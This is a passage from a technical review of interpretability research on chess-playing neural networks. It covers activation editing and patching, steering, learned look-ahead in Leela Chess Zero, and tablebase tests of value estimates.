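Changing the board position instead of the activations would avoid these problems, but chess concepts are too entangled for this to work well. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which can't leave the line of attack without exposing its king to check. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much the opponent's ability to capture the queen affects the network's output. Moving the queen off the line removes the possible capture, but it also puts the king in check and changes many other concepts.

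The researcher could avoid the check by removing the attacking piece, but this changes material. Placing another piece between the attacker and the queen changes material or piece activity. The example therefore shows that no change to the board affects only one concept, though it doesn't show that check is unavoidable.

Editing the activations can change the signal for a queen capture without moving any pieces. McGrath and colleagues note that this tests whether the network uses the part of its activations that seems to encode the concept, not what would happen if the position were different. They warn that the edit may push the network far from any state it normally reaches, so the later layers may compute nonsense. AlphaZero sets negative activations in every block's output to 0 and caps large ones at 15, so an edit that leaves an activation at −1 creates a state that no chess position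 can produce.

### Patching from a real position

Activation patching, which Du used to study ladders in Leela Zero, reduces this risk by copying in activations that the network computed for another position. But the combination of copied and original activations may still be unusual.

What patching can show depends on which positions and activations are used. Copying a whole layer reproduces the other position's output, unless some information bypasses that layer. Copying a few activations is more informative, but only if the two positions differ in little besides the concept. Two chess positions that differ by one pawn also differ in which files are open and which squares the pawns protect, so a patch between them may transfer that information along with the material lead.

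A researcher can narrow the patch to one direction. If **h**_A and **h**_B are the activations for positions A and B, the edit

**h**′_A = **h**_A + (**w** · **h**_B − **w** · **h**_A)**w** / |**w**|²

gives position A the probe reading of position B and leaves everything at right angles to **w** unchanged. The reading is then one that occurs in a real position. The edit still has the weakness of the two-activation example, because the probe's direction may overlap with other concepts.

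### Steering and random directions

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. It can show whether strengthening a concept changes the output as expected, but a large enough addition in almost any direction will alter the output. A common control is to add a random vector of the same length. If the output changes just as much, the effect isn't specific to the concept.

Random vectors are a weaker control than they seem. In a layer with 16,384 activations, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. The typical cosine between them is 1/√16,384, or 1/128, so less than 1% of a random vector's length typically lies along any particular direction the network uses. A concept vector can easily have a larger effect than random vectors just because it points in a direction the network uses, even if that direction represents a different concept.

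Random directions also can't show that the edited state is realistic. They test whether a disturbance of a certain size disrupts the network, but a random disturbance may have little effect on the later layers while one of the same size along a sensitive direction has a large effect. Better controls would use differences between real positions that match on the concept, or directions for other concepts that a probe can decode equally well. Pálsson and Björnsson's deliberately irrelevant concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, would be a good candidate.

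If an edit makes a network play worse, that is only weak evidence that it changed the intended concept, because damage to a network usually weakens its play. An improvement is stronger evidence because it is much harder to explain as damage.

### Amplifying strategic themes in AlphaZero

An improvement of this kind is what Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of their study with grandmasters, looked for in AlphaZero. They used 14 of the 15 themes in the Strategic Test Suite, such as knight outposts and king activity. Each theme has 100 positions, with a set of moves that count as solutions. For each position, the researchers replaced a layer's activations **z** with

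**z̃** = (1 − α)**z** + αβ(‖**z**‖ / ‖**v**‖)**v**

where **v** is the theme's concept vector, α is between 0 and 1, and β sets the size of the push. They then checked whether the policy head's favourite move was a solution. If A is the share of puzzles solved without the edit and Ã the share with it, the relative improvement is (Ã − A)/A.

The researchers tested two layers before the policy and value heads separate and one in the policy head. Amplifying a concept could improve AlphaZero's results on that concept's puzzles, and the largest gains came from the vectors that had separated new examples most accurately. The paper shows these gains only in a plot. It also has a table of trial runs on two randomly chosen themes, with different values of β, which sets how strongly the concept is amplified. The policy-head score was highest at β = 0.01, where it was 59.42, compared with 58.58 at β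 = 0.1, 47.75 at β = 1 and 40.33 at β = 2. These scores compare values of β with each other, not with the unedited network.

At the preferred β of 0.01, the formula shrinks the original activations by a fraction α and amplifies the concept by adding a vector whose length is 1% of the amount removed. With α = 0.5, the activations lose half their length, and the added vector is 0.5% as long as the original. This vector can still matter because most of its entries are zero. With the same α, if all 16,384 activations were equal and **v** had a single non-zero entry, the formula would add 0.64 times that activation's original size. But shrinking alone could also change the preferred move, and setting β to zero would measure that effect.

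The link between a vector's accuracy and the gain suggests that the vectors contribute, since the shrinking is the same for all of them. However, sets of vectors that differ in accuracy also differ in theme, and some themes' puzzles may be easier to improve on. Amplifying each theme's vector on every other theme's puzzles would separate the two explanations. It would also test whether a vector represents its theme or just something common to good moves. Schut and colleagues used random vectors to choose comparison positions when they taught concepts to a weaker network, and those vectors could also have served as a control here.

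### Editing the board inside a move predictor

Researchers can check an edit more directly when the concept determines which moves are legal. They first ran such tests on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from Othello, a game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model never received a picture of the board. According to *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, it learned from random games and only had to predict legal moves, not good ones. Probes could recover the board from its activations, and using the probes to edit the encoded board changed the model's predictions.

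The original Othello experiments needed non-linear probes, but later work found that linear ones were enough if they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that these linear methods gave poor results on a model trained on human Othello games. He suspected that its training set of 132,921 games was too small, so he trained chess models on 16 million human games. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in his 16-layer model, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one.

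To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations but left the move list unchanged. He then drew five moves from the model and checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece.

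This increase alone might mean only that the edit stopped the model from moving the pawn. Stronger evidence comes from checking the same moves against the original board, where the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. The edited model sometimes moved another piece onto c2, which is legal only if the square is empty, so it was using the pawn's absence to decide where its other pieces could move. The edit also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

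Karvonen also edited an estimate of the players' skill, which the model needs because strong and weak players choose different moves. He subtracted the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model played Stockfish at its lowest level. The table gives the percentage of games won, from 5,000 games per setting:

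| Model and start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The large improvement from adding the skill vector after random opening moves is the best evidence that the model uses its skill estimate. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves look like the play of beginners, so the model predicts more beginner moves. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* supports this explanation with a probe that classified 99.4% of players in such games as weak. Adding the skill vector apparently lets the model use chess knowledge it already had. The losses after subtracting the vector are weaker evidence because general damage to the model could also cause them, although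 Karvonen kept over 98% of the moves legal.

### Where an edit works

The layer where a probe is most accurate may be a poor place to intervene. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on 94 million online chess games and edited its internal representation of the board. They scored each edit by the probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders.

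In an earlier preprint of the paper, Davis and colleagues report that probes were most accurate in later layers, while edits worked best in earlier ones. By the later layers, the model may already have used the board to work out its move, so editing the board there would come too late, even though probes can still read it easily. They conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict how well an edit will work. Schut and colleagues found that more accurate vectors gave larger gains, but they compared different vectors within a layer. Accuracy might therefore help in choosing between vectors in the same layer, but not in choosing which layer to edit.

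The low score for sparse autoencoders contrasts with a comparison in Othello-GPT, where *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* found that autoencoders gave more distinctive features, while linear probes mainly picked out features that correlated with accurate classification. A feature can be easier to interpret but less effective for editing. The result also depends on how researchers build the edit. Davis and colleagues converted sparse features into vectors for entire board facts, whereas Lin and colleagues steered BT4 with individual features.

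The size of an edit must be chosen as carefully as its location. Davis and colleagues scaled each vector to half the length of the model's normalised activations. Much smaller edits had little effect, and edits more than ten times as large produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the best size falls exponentially as the list of moves gets longer. An edit size that works early in a game may therefore disrupt the model later, so using one size throughout could make a concept look unused at one stage and essential at another.

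### An experiment on the value head

Researchers scored all of these edits by their effect on moves. Schut and colleagues deliberately left out the value, and the models trained by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues have no value head. The policy and value heads apply different weights to the final activations, so an edit could change the preferred move without affecting the value, or the reverse. Schut and colleagues did find that the value head still encodes familiar concepts. Their inequalities for Stockfish's terms held on 75% of new examples in the value head's first layer, about the same share as just before the heads separate. This doesn't show that the value depends on those terms.

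An experiment on one of Leela's public networks could test whether it uses material and king safety. Researchers would fit a direction for each concept, set the activation along that direction to its average, and record the win, draw and loss probabilities without any search. They would have to edit several layers at once, because later layers could otherwise recalculate material from the positions of the pieces. A newly trained probe should confirm that the concept is no longer readable.

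Comparing values before and after the edit wouldn't by itself distinguish removing the material concept from general damage to the network. General damage might pull every value towards zero, which would lower the value for players ahead in material and raise it for those behind, just as removing the material concept should. The researchers would therefore need two groups of positions that have the same value, such as a Q of 0.5, for different reasons. In one group, the player might be two pawns ahead with both kings equally safe. In the other, material might be equal and the opponent's king exposed. If the network uses both concepts separately, removing the material concept should lower Q mainly in the first group, and removing the king safety concept should lower it mainly in the second. General damage would lower it in both.

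The researchers could then patch in material readings from other positions and see whether Q rises steadily with the material lead. As a control, they could patch in differences of the same size between positions with equal material. If Q didn't change with material, they would still have to rule out another copy of the concept, perhaps in a non-linear form, that their probes had missed.

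## Look-ahead and safety preferences in Leela Chess Zero

Most concepts in the experiments so far, such as material and king safety, describe the current position. A sacrifice can score badly on all of them and still win because of the moves that follow. A network that only added up such concepts would need a tree search to find such a sacrifice. McGrath and colleagues saw a hint of look-ahead in AlphaZero, but their probes couldn't show whether the network was calculating replies or recognising familiar arrangements of pieces.

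*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for more direct evidence in T82, one of Leela's transformers. The study used only T82's policy head, which reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even without tree search.

### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

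Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a smaller Leela network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that T82 failed, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the best line in them. This left about 22,500 puzzles, many of them involving sacrifices. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The results therefore apply to sharp positions, and they don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position.

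### Information about the third move

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position with one small change, such as an added or removed piece. They chose changes that greatly affected T82's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the changed position to the original for one square and one layer at a time. They measured the resulting drop in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

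In early layers, the most important square is the one where the two positions differ, and in late layers it is the square where the first move lands. Both are unsurprising, because the inputs differ only at the first square and the policy head uses the second to score the move. In the middle layers, however, the most important square is often where the third move will land. At layer 10, patching this square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. In the example, the choice of the knight move depends on activations for h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later.

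One of the network's 360 attention heads, head 12 in layer 12, carries some of this information to where the policy head can use it. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight matters less, so the information must also travel by other routes.

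The researchers also found 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute which squares it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that moved there. They used only puzzles with longer lines, so that there was still something to calculate after the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

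Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands:

Pr(y) = softmax_y(**h**_yᵀ Uᵀ V **h**_t + c)

Here t is the square where the first move lands, **h**_t and **h**_y are the activations of squares t and y, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. Softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. The probe compares pairs of squares as an attention head does. It was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

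These results are strong evidence that T82 does more than add up static concepts, but weaker evidence that it calculates move by move. Patching would also show that h4 matters if T82 had learned a common combination, such as giving up a knight on g6 to open the way for a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the opponent's second move, which a step-by-step calculation would have to consider. They suggest this is because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

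### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting each player's moves separately. Patching the square where the fifth move lands affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The probe for the seventh move did only somewhat better than one trained on a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

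The size of the effect depends on who captures what. The fifth move's square matters a lot if the opponent has just captured the piece that made the third move, but hardly matters if the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz found similar differences for the third move. The same attention head, head 12 in layer 12, is important for the sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up wherever it occurs in the line, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer matters more when the line doesn't end in checkmate.

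Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A general look-ahead procedure would reuse one mechanism at several depths, but a network that had learned the pattern of a sacrifice and its follow-up could do the same.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. To test whether T82 compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The network's choice therefore depends partly on what could follow each move.

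### Reading a move distribution at each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, investigates puzzles in which T82 doesn't play the winning line, even though it may represent it. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique from language-model research, to calculate which moves T82 would rank highest if its computation stopped after a given layer.

Each layer of T82 updates the activations **h** of a square in two steps:

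**h**′ = LN(α**h** + attention(**h**))

**h**″ = LN(α**h**′ + MLP(**h**′))

Here α is a constant and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a square's 768 numbers to a standard average and spread and multiplies each by a learned factor. To read layer ℓ, the researchers set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the rescaling, because the policy head was trained on rescaled activations. They then apply the unchanged policy head to all 64 squares, which gives a probability π_ℓ(m) for every legal move m. For the last of the 15 layers, these probabilities are T82's actual output.

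The method trains no new parameters. Some alternatives train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. They checked that the readings make sense by having them play against each other, each choosing its most probable move. The layers are numbered from 0:

| Reading taken after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (output) |
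|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The preferences don't converge smoothly on the final choice. In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. This move leads after layer 6 with 26.7%, but a losing queen check leads after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads after layer 12 with 51.7%. The knight sacrifice then rises to 49.2% after layer 13 and 87.5% in the output. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, a layer's ranking of the moves has little correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12.

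### Solutions that disappear

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. The rook sacrifice in this example wins the opponent's queen:

| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7, check (correct) | 82.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% |
| King to f1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 53.0% |

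Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles with dropped solutions, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except that T82 had to fail to solve them. They also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it can find the rest of the line after the first move. For comparison, they collected 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

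Of the puzzles with dropped solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of those are mates in two.

An early layer can also find such a move by chance. Early layers favour captures, and the 14 layers before the last provide many chances to favour the right capture or check. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the dropped solutions. Patching again showed that the square of the third move matters in the middle and late layers. The probe predicted this move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

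The patching results cover 5,597 of the 8,648 puzzles, because the rest had no suitable changed position or had squares that played more than one role. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles.

They also tested whether the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and removed the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other weights in the same head instead. Also removing the corresponding weight in a head of layer 13 raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower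 bounds because look-ahead may reach the output by other routes too. The results show that many of the intermediate solutions aren't luck, but they don't rule out luck for the rest.

Most of the solutions disappear in the last layer's MLP. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the solution is still present after that layer's attention step, and the MLP is the only step left in the trunk.

### A late shift towards safety

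The quiet replacement moves suggested that the late layers prefer safe play. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's terms for king safety and threats. If a move m leads from position s to position s′, the change in a term c is c(s′) − c(s), always from the point of view of the player making the move. A layer's preference for the term is the average change, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

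Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Suppose a player has only two legal moves, a check that lowers their own king safety by 30 hundredths of a pawn and a king move that raises it by 20. If a layer gives the check a probability of 80%, the layer's preference is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 20 = −20. If a later layer gives the check only 40%, its preference is 0.

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

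This formula measures which moves a layer prefers, not what the layer represents. The late layers also play much better chess. Unsound attacks are a common fault of weak play, so an improving player would show the same shift without any general preference for safety. Kramnik described a similar improvement during AlphaZero's training, with later versions no longer overestimating their attacks. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that a preference for safety causes the dropped solutions.

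### Steering against the safety terms

To test the cause, the researchers changed the activations. For each layer and each Stockfish term, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change Δc for the final output. They averaged the result over squares and positions to get a direction **v** of length 1, and then replaced each square's activations with

**h**′ = **h** + αn**v**

where n is the average length of the layer's activations and α is the strength of the push, a different quantity from the constant in the layer formula. A negative α makes the network give less weight to the term. The best setting gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13 and with α = −0.5. This is a large change, half as long as a typical activation vector.

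The researchers tested the steering on 10,000 general puzzles, of which T82 normally solves 88.6%. To avoid choosing a setting that worked only by chance, they picked the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half. Over 200 repetitions, that rate averaged 92.4%. On the whole set, the best setting solved 519 puzzles that T82 normally misses and failed 129 that it normally solves. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 dropped solutions, after the researchers removed the few that also appeared in the general set.

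The 71.7% can't include any losses, since T82 had already failed all of those puzzles. The general set better shows how specific the effect is. On that set, steering recovered 62.4% of the dropped solutions and solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Together with the 519 gains, these percentages imply about 450 dropped solutions and 700 puzzles that no layer had solved. About 240 of the gains therefore came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. Steering away from safety seems to make T82 better at this kind of puzzle in general, besides restoring dropped solutions.

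As a control, Sandmann and colleagues tested 50 random directions, choosing the steering strength in the same way. Both threats terms and the term for the opponent's king clearly beat the random average. The term for the player's own king helped only in the last layers. Random directions are only a weak control, as in other steering experiments.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the directions simply promote captures, checks and sacrifices. The first move is one of these in 98.3% of the dropped solutions. The researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes such moves from the other candidates. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 for two measures of success. But the three most effective safety terms steered better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the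 other terms. Promoting such moves therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that T82 has its own concept of safety. The researchers built each direction from its effect on the output, so it pushes T82 towards moves that Stockfish's formula rates as riskier, whatever the activations represent. The formula is only a stand-in for T82's assessment, and it scores the position immediately after a move, when a sacrifice usually looks worst.

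The puzzles also favour riskier play. Each has a clear winning move, often a sacrifice, whereas most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes. A higher solve rate therefore doesn't mean the steered network would win more games.

Another result supports the idea that steering counteracts something in the last layer. With steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king, the network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In puzzles where this recovered a dropped solution, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. The steering mostly weakened the last layer's correction instead of helping earlier layers find the move.

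All the steering and patching experiments used T82. Sandmann and colleagues also found dropped solutions in Leela networks of other sizes, but they didn't test the cause there. The missed checkmate in BT4, a newer network, is a similar case. Lin and colleagues think BT4 overrated White's defences.

### Why the value head prefers the correct move

In 97.0% of the dropped solutions, T82's value head gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move T82 chooses. This sounds like a contradiction between the two heads, but they are evaluating different positions. The policy head has to choose before the sacrifice, while the value head in this comparison receives the position after it. Given the original position, the value head doesn't recognise the win either:

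| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped solutions | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the rook sacrifice example, T82's estimated win probability is 20.0% before the sacrifice and 99.5% after it. T82 can therefore evaluate the resulting position well, but it fails to connect this evaluation to the position one move earlier.

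Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value head's win probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move. These averages are close to T82's direct estimates before the move. For the dropped solutions, the average is 23.0% and the direct estimate is 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average policy probability of 16.9%.

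But the value head learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, and the search would nearly always find the sacrifice. If the search played the correct move 93% of the time and won 75.6% of the games that followed, the win probability from the original position would be at least 70%. By this rough calculation, the value head's 21.6% is far too low a prediction of self-play results. The layer-by-layer readings used only the policy head, so they don't show whether the value estimate also falls in the last layers.

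### What the training target would have been

T82's policy head learned to imitate a search, so it might have missed these sacrifices because the search missed them too. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on each puzzle with the self-play settings used to generate T82's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

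The search succeeds because it tries every legal move at least once, including the sacrifice, and the value head then rates the resulting position as good. So the fault lies in what the network learned, not in the training target. These positions probably never occurred in training. A rule that favours safe moves would reduce the loss on most training positions, and T82 may also apply it to positions where the rule fails.

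The 93.1% figure comes from searches the researchers ran with T82 itself. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82 learned from searches by an earlier network, whose value head may have judged some of the sacrifices less accurately. T82's training targets could therefore have been worse than the figure suggests.

With enough search, the full engine recovers nearly all the dropped solutions. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The table shows how often each plays the correct first move:

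| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped solutions, normal output | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Dropped solutions, layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved puzzles, normal output | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved puzzles, layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

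The first column partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, since by definition the normal output fails all the dropped solutions and passes all the solved puzzles. The column therefore can't show whether the last layer helps overall. The tournament between layers is a fairer test, and in it the last layer added about 600 Elo points.

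## Endgame tablebases as a check on value estimates

Sandmann and colleagues tested T82 on puzzles, which have a single and often striking solution. An endgame tablebase gives the exact result of every position with few enough pieces, including ordinary positions, so researchers can use it to count how often a network is wrong.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, explain that programs build tablebases by working backwards from finished games. A program lists every legal arrangement of a set of pieces and starts with the checkmates, which are losses for the player to move. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program applies these rules until they settle no more positions,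 and the remaining ones are draws. Captures and promotions lead to endgames with other pieces, so the program has to solve those first.

The finished table gives each position a value v\* of 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move, and it satisfies

v\*(s) = maxₘ [−v\*(sₘ)]

where sₘ is the position after move m. Most tablebases also store a distance. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis, lists the common ones. Depth to mate is the number of half-moves until checkmate if the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. Depth to zeroing is the number of half-moves until a capture or a pawn move.

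Tablebases now cover endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free seven-piece tablebase. According to Anderson and colleagues, an earlier proprietary one took up more than a hundred terabytes.

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 100 consecutive half-moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the result of a position can depend on how many such half-moves the players have already made. If a win needs 20 more half-moves before the next capture, it is still a win when the count is 50, but the opponent can claim a draw when the count is 90. A tablebase that stores only depth to mate does not account for the rule. The longest win with queen and rook against queen takes 131 half-moves, and under the rule it is a win only if the stronger side can force a capture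 or checkmate within the first 100.

### Leela's mistakes in small endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in a shorter paper with the same title as the thesis, compared Leela's moves with a tablebase. They used a convolutional network with 30 residual blocks from the T60 training run, and tested every three- and four-piece position in nine endgames where the choice of move affects the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow winning move counted as correct, even if repeated slow moves would allow a draw under the fifty-move rule.

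The "raw policy" column counts mistakes when the program simply plays the policy head's favourite move. The other columns come from tree searches with 400 and 1,600 simulations:

| Endgame | Positions | Raw policy | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
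| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

In the other two endgames, queen or rook against a bare king, the raw policy made no mistakes. Over all the four-piece positions, it was wrong 0.23% of the time, and a search with 1,600 simulations reduced that to 0.0004%. A network from very early in the same training run was wrong in 10% of these positions without search and 0.8% with 400 simulations, so further training reduced errors more than a small search did.

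Errors become more common with more pieces. In a sample of positions with queen and rook against queen, Haque and colleagues found that the raw policy was wrong 1.86% of the time, and a search with 1,600 simulations was wrong 0.028% of the time. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a later version of Leela, set to match Stockfish at a rating of 2850. Its raw policy made mistakes in 3.4% of won positions with bishop and knight against pawn. It also made mistakes in 0.96% of won positions with queen against bare king, where Haque and colleagues' network made none, so these figures probably don't represent Leela at full strength. Neither study tested Leela's newer transformers.

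In the queen v rook endgame, search corrected every mistake in positions where the win or loss was only a few moves away, and the mistakes that remained involved long lines. The raw policy made mistakes most often at distances from mate that few positions share, even when those distances were short. This suggests that the network plays worst where it had few training examples, although Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

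### What the value head gets wrong

These counts measure moves. Haque and colleagues leave the value head's overall accuracy to future work, but they do report its output in several positions where Leela had trouble. Each value below is for the position after the move, from the point of view of the player who made it:

| Endgame | Value after a winning move | Value after a drawing move | When search finds a win |
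|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen, mate within five half-moves | 0.35 | 0.01 | After a few simulations |
| Queen v queen, a longer win | 0.27 | 0.28 | By 800 simulations |
| Pawn v rook | 0.85 and 0.39 | 0.91 | After about 12,000 simulations |

In the first position, the policy head gives slightly more probability to the drawing move, and the value head corrects this. In the third, White has a pawn one step from promotion, and the value head rates a drawn position above two won ones. The search recovers only when it reaches later positions that the value head evaluates more accurately.

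Search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one position with queen and rook against queen, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until about 80,000. Haque attributes such failures to value errors that persist throughout part of the search tree. KataGo's search fails on circular groups for the same reason.

### When a value below 1 is correct

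Because the value head predicts the results of imperfect self-play games, its output can differ from v\* without being wrong. A drawn position can deserve a higher value than a won one if the draw is hard for the opponent to hold and the win is hard to find. Anderson and colleagues mention a similar problem with their definition of a blunder. The tablebase treats all drawing moves as equal, but one that makes the opponent's task easy may be a worse practical choice than another.

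Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how often self-play results contradict perfect play in Connect Four, a solved game. They trained an AlphaZero-style program, had it play 60 games against itself, and checked every position with an exact solver. The player to move was theoretically lost in 814 positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%). Value outputs that matched these results would therefore average at least 0.144 − 0.856, or about −0.71, instead of the −1 expected under perfect play.

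Imperfect play doesn't explain every low value. In the position with mate within five half-moves, Leela's value after the winning move was only 0.35. With 400 simulations, the same network made 36 mistakes in two million positions of this endgame, and self-play uses 800 simulations. It would win almost every self-play game from this position, so the value should be close to 1. The 0.91 in the pawn v rook endgame is harder to judge. It would be correct only if White won at least 91% of self-play games from a position that Black can draw.

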